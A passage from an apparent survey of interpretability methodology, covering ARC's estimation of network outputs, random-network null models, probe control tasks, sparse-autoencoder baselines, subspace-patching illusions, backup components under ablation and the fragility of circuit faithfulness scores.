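For the smallest network, the researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. They also measured, in bits, how surprising the facts they relied on were. A weight being positive when it could as easily have been negative counts as one bit, and two coefficients agreeing to within one part in 2^11 counts as about 11. The total was around 40 bits. They consider a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and they think it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard.

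The network with 432 parameters is more instructive. The researchers found that five of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one recent entry. They extended this idea to design their own network, which reached 99 per cent accuracy. This would be a satisfying result in many interpretability papers, but they could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones they had designed, and they had no way to handle the errors in their approximations. They therefore could not use what they knew to produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and they regard their explanation as incomplete.

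ARC has done much better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any inputs. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greatest for rare events.

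They also prove a version of the result for a fixed number of layers of width *n*, certain activation functions and a small enough target error ε. Under these conditions, their method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The advantage therefore grows with width but shrinks with depth, and AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the method, describes it as breaking down in deeper networks. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes, according to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

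This is progress on the obstacle that Gross and colleagues identified, because a random network consists entirely of structureless noise. Results are weaker for trained networks, which mix noise with learned structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported only partial progress in 2025 on MLPs with a single hidden layer and a trained output layer. In earlier experiments on small language models, discussed in the talk *Low probability estimation*, estimates based on the models' internals did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that treat the model as a black box. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and passing it to an estimator. He says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

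## Controlled experiments on exploratory methods: explanations found where none exist

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center knew that their account of the 432-parameter network was incomplete because they could compare it with the network's measured accuracy. Exploratory findings seldom come with such a check. Someone who notices a pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron, for example, usually has no independent record of what the neuron does. Researchers can address this by testing the exploratory method on a system whose workings they already know.

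The cheapest such system is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism for recognising sentiment or grammar. How much a finding is worth depends on the ratio

P(method reports a mechanism | there is one) / P(method reports a mechanism | there is none)

If a method gives equally convincing explanations of trained and random networks, its explanation of a trained network is not evidence that training put a mechanism there. The random network serves as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism. In one such test, researchers scrambled an image classifier's weights and got nearly the same saliency maps.

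### The salmon and the random BERT

*What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2009) describes a well-known null model in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond.

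The cause is the number of tests, as with attention heads that pass a test by luck. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume), so even at a threshold of one in a thousand, about 130 will pass from noise alone. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) used the fish to argue for multiple-comparison correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, most simply by dividing the threshold by that number. Most neuroscientists already made some correction of this kind, and Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he was addressing the minority who did not.

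*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT. The researchers fed the network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they correlated each principal component (a direction in which the activations vary most) with whether the review was positive or negative. Some components passed the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with some success.

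A multiple-comparison correction should remove the correlations, which are individually weak. The researchers omitted it to imitate the original study. The probe's success would remain after such a correction because it is not due to chance. A random network still gives every word its own vector and transforms it in the same way each time, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn to match these activations to sentiment labels even though the network does not compute sentiment. Only a comparison with random networks shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from this.

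The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher applies the same method to *B* randomised copies of the network and computes

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to bring it just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. For the location of places, they kept the word embeddings (the vectors with which a network starts) of a small trained model, Pythia-160M, and randomised everything above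 them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the final layers.

The sentiment test showed that most of the probe's success did not depend on BERT's training. A comparison with guessing would not have revealed this. The result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed that advantage.

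### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Love" might always be an adverb. Since nothing about English predicts these tags, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

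selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real part-of-speech tags, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, it scored 92.3 per cent on the real version and 93.0 per cent on the random one. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did and barely reduced accuracy on the part-of-speech task.

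Selectivity can also reveal a difference that barely shows in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings and probed its output for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied on something else there, presumably information about grammar that ELMo takes from the context.

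Critics accept the need for a baseline but dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has to keep one tag in the control. The best model for such a task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had found the opposite. The researchers suspect the fault lies in the assumption that a random task cannot be encoded in the model's activations. If the activations identify each word clearly, they already contain a good part of the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels,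 which its researchers say avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

The control task therefore measures one shortcut, and other shortcuts need their own controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if the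 control covers the likely shortcuts, but it is still only a claim that the property is present in the representation.

### Neuron 221

Reading a neuron's top examples can also mislead, even though it involves no probe that could memorise. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* when they examined neuron 221 in the last layer of a trained BERT. Among 164,246 Quora questions, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

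To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
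| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The low figure in the last row shows that the patterns are at least partly real. But a random direction in BERT's activation space did as well as a neuron, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. Each neuron showed an average of about 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changes between datasets. Annotators contributed too, with one finding 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

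This null model differs from a random network because BERT's weights were trained and only the directions were random, so it tests whether neurons are privileged but not whether training created the patterns. The study also found some directions with a stable meaning, although ten top examples from one dataset are a poor way to find them. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This held in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of word-neuron pairs. By chance, it should happen in a single dataset 1.7 per cent of the time and in four independent datasets about once in 13 million.

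### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The latents, or dictionary entries, of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were supposed to be easier to interpret than single neurons, because each latent should respond to one thing. Dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to describe each latent from the examples that activate it most, then score how well the description predicts where the latent is active.

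Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared

- the trained network,
- versions with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, with and without the word embeddings,
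- the network as it was before training began, and
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that "cat" never looked the same twice.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance even though it keeps the trained weights. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. To score well, the SAE evidently needs a consistent vector for each word, which a random network provides.

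Individual latents illustrate this. In layer 20 of a fully randomised network, one latent responds to the fragment "Stark", as in the town of Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Its automatic description was instead about people with authority over something. A latent in another random network responds to the word "tasks". By contrast, one in the trained network responds to several words in phrases about economic development.

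Heap and colleagues looked for a number that captures this difference. If a latent has a share *p*_*t* of its activation on token *t*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ_*t* *p*_*t* log *p*_*t*

The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. It increased from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that covered many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone is not a good measure of quality, since the control had the highest entropy of all, but combining entropy with description accuracy separates cases that the usual scores do not distinguish.

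### Dictionaries that disagree

Even if the latents do reflect training, they might not be the unique and complete list of basic features that researchers had hoped a large enough SAE would find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29, so the smaller SAE was missing something. A larger SAE would fix this, but larger SAEs also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each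 of the nine combinations its own latent, so that only one is active. Training rewards having few active latents, so it favours the nine combinations over the six basic properties.

Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first SAE, which had 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the decomposition accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance, and because it also comes from an SAE, there is no more reason to consider its pieces basic than the latents it splits.

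SAEs can learn different latents even when they are the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its partner was a close match. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents in a small Pythia model and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

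Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. They could still be real features if the network has more features than any SAE can hold and each run learns a different selection. In the simplest version of this account, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would cover more of the same features, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. This isn't decisive, since longer training increased the overlap and large dictionaries may need more of it. Consistency between runs also depends a good deal on the type of SAE. An older type was much more consistent, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of that type had found over 90 per cent of latents shared.

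### Random dictionaries for a trained network

In none of these comparisons are the correct features known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, by adding about 20 at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

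When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, so that measure alone could not distinguish them. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

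Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately weakened ones on real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In their main baseline, each latent starts at a random direction and stays close to it throughout training.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
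| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" understates how much the latents can learn. Each latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that one (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is large in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

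The stricter baselines are more informative, and they score worse. With directions fixed at random, variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With the inputs to which each latent responds largely fixed at random, variance explained was 0.60 and the editing score 0.63, and only about 30 per cent of latents had descriptions more than 70 per cent accurate. So most of the measures do separate a trained dictionary from a truly random one. The exception is detecting a concept with a single latent, where fixed random directions matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one comparison. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents (73,728 here), some will track any given concept by luck, just as some of the salmon's voxels appeared active by chance.

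### What random networks keep, and what published findings can claim

The usual defence of SAEs against these results is that a random network is not empty. Heap and colleagues make the point themselves. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the few that are active and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into

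*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same features are active, though in new directions, and an SAE can find them. In experiments on artificial data, random layers even seemed to make activations sparser. So the latent for "Stark" describes something true about the text that the random network passed along, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned it.

This defence is sound, but it limits what a published dictionary can show. Latents that merely track words can also have a high average description score, so such a score is weak evidence of learned computation. Much of the early case for SAEs relied on these scores. This does not mean the published latents are false. Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer language models in which description scores did separate trained from random networks, and another in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess-playing models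 than in random ones. They suggest that chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to preserve. If that is right, the random baseline matters most for features close to the wording of a text and least for abstract ones.

Interventions provide stronger evidence for a claim. When experimenters swapped in California features, Claude changed its answer to "Sacramento". This was a change in a trained model's behaviour, and a random network has no correct answers to change. But Korznikov's editing scores show that interventions have limits. Dictionaries with fixed random directions achieved a fair share of the successful edits, because the procedure can select whichever latents happen to carry the fact. A successful edit shows that the chosen latents together carry the information, but not that the model itself uses each of them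 as a unit. The disagreement between SAEs suggests that often it does not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes rules for reporting, but it exempts exploratory work from its framework on the grounds that such work exists to generate hypotheses. A latent found without a baseline can still suggest a good hypothesis. The right null model for testing that hypothesis depends on the claim. A fully random network is the baseline for the claim that training produced the latent, random layers on trained embeddings for the claim that the later layers add something, and random directions in the trained network for the claim that a particular unit is special. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which were used to build the attribution graphs of Claude, and do not assume that their numbers carry over, though they note that the same baselines would work for transcoders.

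## Controlled experiments on causal methods: tests that pass for the wrong explanation

Edits can succeed even when they use a dictionary of random directions, and a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing when errors cancel. Researchers have found similar failures in most of the field's other causal tests, often by running them on networks whose workings they already knew.

### A patch that opens its own pathway

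DAS and similar methods patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can make the network behave as though a feature had changed, even when the direction doesn't carry that feature.

Let *b* be the activation on the base input, *s* the activation on the source input and *v* a direction of length 1. The patch shifts *b* along *v* until it extends as far in that direction as *s* does:

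patched = *b* + (*s* · *v* − *b* · *v*) *v*

Now suppose that *v* lies halfway between two directions at right angles to each other:

- **A disconnected direction.** The two inputs differ along it, but later layers ignore it.
- **A dormant direction.** The two inputs do not differ along it, but later layers would respond if something changed it.

Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them does, because it adds half of the activation difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one. The network never uses this path without the patch.

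Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. An input *x* produces the activations (*x*, 0, *x*) in three neurons, and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The third neuron therefore carries the number, the output ignores the first neuron, and the second is always 0. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the results are:

| Run | Activations | Output |
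|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Base, patched along the third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Base, patched along the diagonal of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two rows are equally good if we look only at the output, but in the last row the neuron that normally carries the number still holds a 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for which of the two positions in the sentence to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these groups of heads but contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find one direction for this position signal inside the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often it switched the model's prediction to the wrong name.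 If a patch removes more than 100 per cent of the logit difference, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
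| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half the logit difference, while patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that cannot influence the MLP's output by itself. Such components are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 channels, so at least three quarters of the dimensions do not affect later layers. The residual-stream direction behaved quite differently, and two pieces of independent evidence supported it. It was close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it.

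The MLP may instead contain two signals about place that normally cancel out, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their best argument against it comes from a null model in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

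The problem also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, single directions in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the ignored part. In layers 20 to 35, interventions along such directions closely matched the edits made by ROME, a method that changes a fact by changing an MLP's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

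### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see the strange directions as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, which a good method should find.

Wu and colleagues object on technical grounds that the test for an illusion also rejects the correct direction in the number-copying network. The third neuron's direction has a part that does not affect the output, since raising the third activation by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They remove this part and calculate that the patch then keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

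That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction, because the output of this small network depends on only one combination of activations. The test therefore cannot distinguish the right direction from the wrong one here, which largely supports the objection. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, whose output can depend on 768 independent combinations.

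Wu and colleagues also argue that there was never good reason to believe in the MLP direction. Patching it switched 4.2 per cent of predictions in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right, which they would treat as a failed search. A patch can remove half the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three patches of this size together would change the answer. The two groups hardly disagree about the data. When Wu and colleagues replicated the experiment, the MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent and the residual-stream direction 70 per cent.

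The experiment on facts had much larger effects, but Makelov and colleagues trained each of its directions on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only represent "return the other answer", and that it would probably fail on any other pair. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 small experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing, or to the result with random weights. A direction that exists whatever the weights are is weak evidence about what the network learned. Both papers support requiring a high score on new examples and then checking by other means that the network itself writes to the direction and reads from it. Makelov and colleagues add that searching the residual stream is safer than searching inside an MLP, since everything at a given position has to pass through the stream.

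### Backup components and tests of necessity

Ablation often makes an important component look unimportant, whereas the subspace illusion makes an unused direction look important. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let everything downstream react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

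When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, pushed it down less. The researchers named the attention response the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla was trained without it.

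Backup components can defeat the simplest test of necessity, which is to remove a component and see whether the behaviour survives. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, the heads that copy the name, from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. On its own, this result could suggest that the name movers hardly matter. But removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Single ablations understate the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed, and the name movers are still working when the backups are removed.

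Gong and colleagues prove that this can be impossible to fix by measuring the intact network more carefully. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same single-ablation effect, which is zero. Their remedy is to measure each component *u* twice, with a known set of components *S* present and with *S* removed:

score of *u* = size of *u*'s effect without *S* − size of *u*'s effect with *S*

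With the name movers as *S*, a documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the network is disrupted. However, a researcher has to know *S* already. The method can complete a circuit that someone has partly found, but a search that removes one component at a time could still miss a pair of components that compensate for each other.

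Researchers still dispute what causes the compensation, but rescaling can account for part of it. The network rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so removing one contribution can change the scale of all the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolated this effect by removing a head in Pythia-160M that no later component could react to. The rescaling still partly compensated for the removal.

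Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most so-called backups never switch on at all. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers turned the signal in these neurons down by degrees, from its normal value (a dose of 1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to its value on the opposite statement (−1), and measured how much each downstream unit contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

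contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of these, 52 had a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights because they oppose the main signal in the normal network and oppose it less as it weakens. In Gemma, one such neuron went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers lowered the dose far below −1. An ordinary ablation compares only two points on the line, so it cannot distinguish a unit whose opposition weakens steadily from one that starts acting when something breaks.

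The straight lines also predicted measurements at intermediate doses that the researchers had held back, which supports their account for this task. But this evidence comes from one task, measured at a single word, and they had picked units linked to words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights, so there may also be some true backups. On either account, a small drop after ablation means that the network can manage without a component, but the intact network may still use it.

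### Faithfulness scores that depend on the method

Testing a whole circuit at once avoids some of these problems, but the score then depends on how the researcher disables everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing such a test: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the original activations with, whether to treat word positions separately, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to change the circuit or the rest of the network. The paper compares seven published studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

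They then retested the IOI circuit, which had preserved 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference in the original study. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and the median went well over 100 per cent when they also treated word positions separately. This result is awkward because that version is the closest to the hypothesis Wang and colleagues proposed. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

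The circuit also scored higher on sentences with the names in one order than in the other, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations. The score also depended on whether percentages were calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent.

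Scores on individual prompts varied widely around these averages. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model itself assigns the two names nearly equal probability and the score's denominator is therefore close to zero. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others.

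Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct circuit should be indisputable. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information, and the program fails. An earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and penalized the algorithms for missing it, even though the algorithms used activations from other inputs as replacements. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit to match the ablation, and had all three algorithms rate connections, each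 recovered it perfectly.

This is a good defence of some of the variation. Zero ablation tests what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation tests what makes it output the right one, so the results should differ. The defence doesn't cover the order of averaging or the number of prompts, which have nothing to do with the question being tested. Sensitivity to those choices is measurement error and should be handled with ordinary statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 analysis that treats interpretability as statistical estimation and studies the variance of EAP-IG, an automatic method for finding circuits. On this view, a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts and should be reported with some indication of how much it would change with another sample.

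### States the network never reaches

Many of these failures happen because the intervention puts the network in a state that no real input produces. In the number-copying network, every real input gives activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*), but the illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1).

Ablation can do this even when it seems to be removing something. Take a neuron whose activation is 3 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, an activation *v* amounts to a dose of

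dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*o* − *a*)

where *a* is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, *o* its activation on the opposite statement and *m* the midpoint between them. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives 2(2.5 − 0)/(2 − 3) = −5, a signal for "false" five times stronger than a real false statement sends. For the false statement the dose is +5. An experimenter who meant to delete the neuron's signal has instead multiplied it by five, in favour of the right answer. Mean ablation comes close to a dose of 0 on average, but it too can give an extreme dose when a pair's two activations are close together.

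*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem directly. According to a summary in *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, a sizeable share of large patching effects come from circuits that the model never activates on normal inputs. The library therefore includes a warning system. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's normal activations and measures how unusual a patched activation *a* is:

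*D* = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

The library flags any activation with *D* above 2. It then classifies the departure as harmless if the patch changes the output by less than a tenth of the difference under study, and as pernicious otherwise.

Such a warning is useful, but the classification is too crude to settle whether an effect is real. Patching the third neuron in the number-copying network has a large effect and gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces either, so the rule would flag this correct patch along with the illusory one. The threshold also looks low. For normal activations, the average of *D*² equals the number of dimensions, so in a space of 768 dimensions an ordinary activation would score around 28 unless the library rescales the distance. Any patch that changes one variable and leaves the rest alone is likely to create an unusual combination, since that is the point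 of the experiment. Staying close to normal activations reduces the risk of a misleading result but doesn't remove it.

### Many explanations that all pass

Even if an experimenter avoids all these errors and an explanation passes with a perfect score, a different explanation might pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to test nearly every candidate explanation.

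The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, the network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The aim is to find out which method the network uses, and where in the network each step happens.

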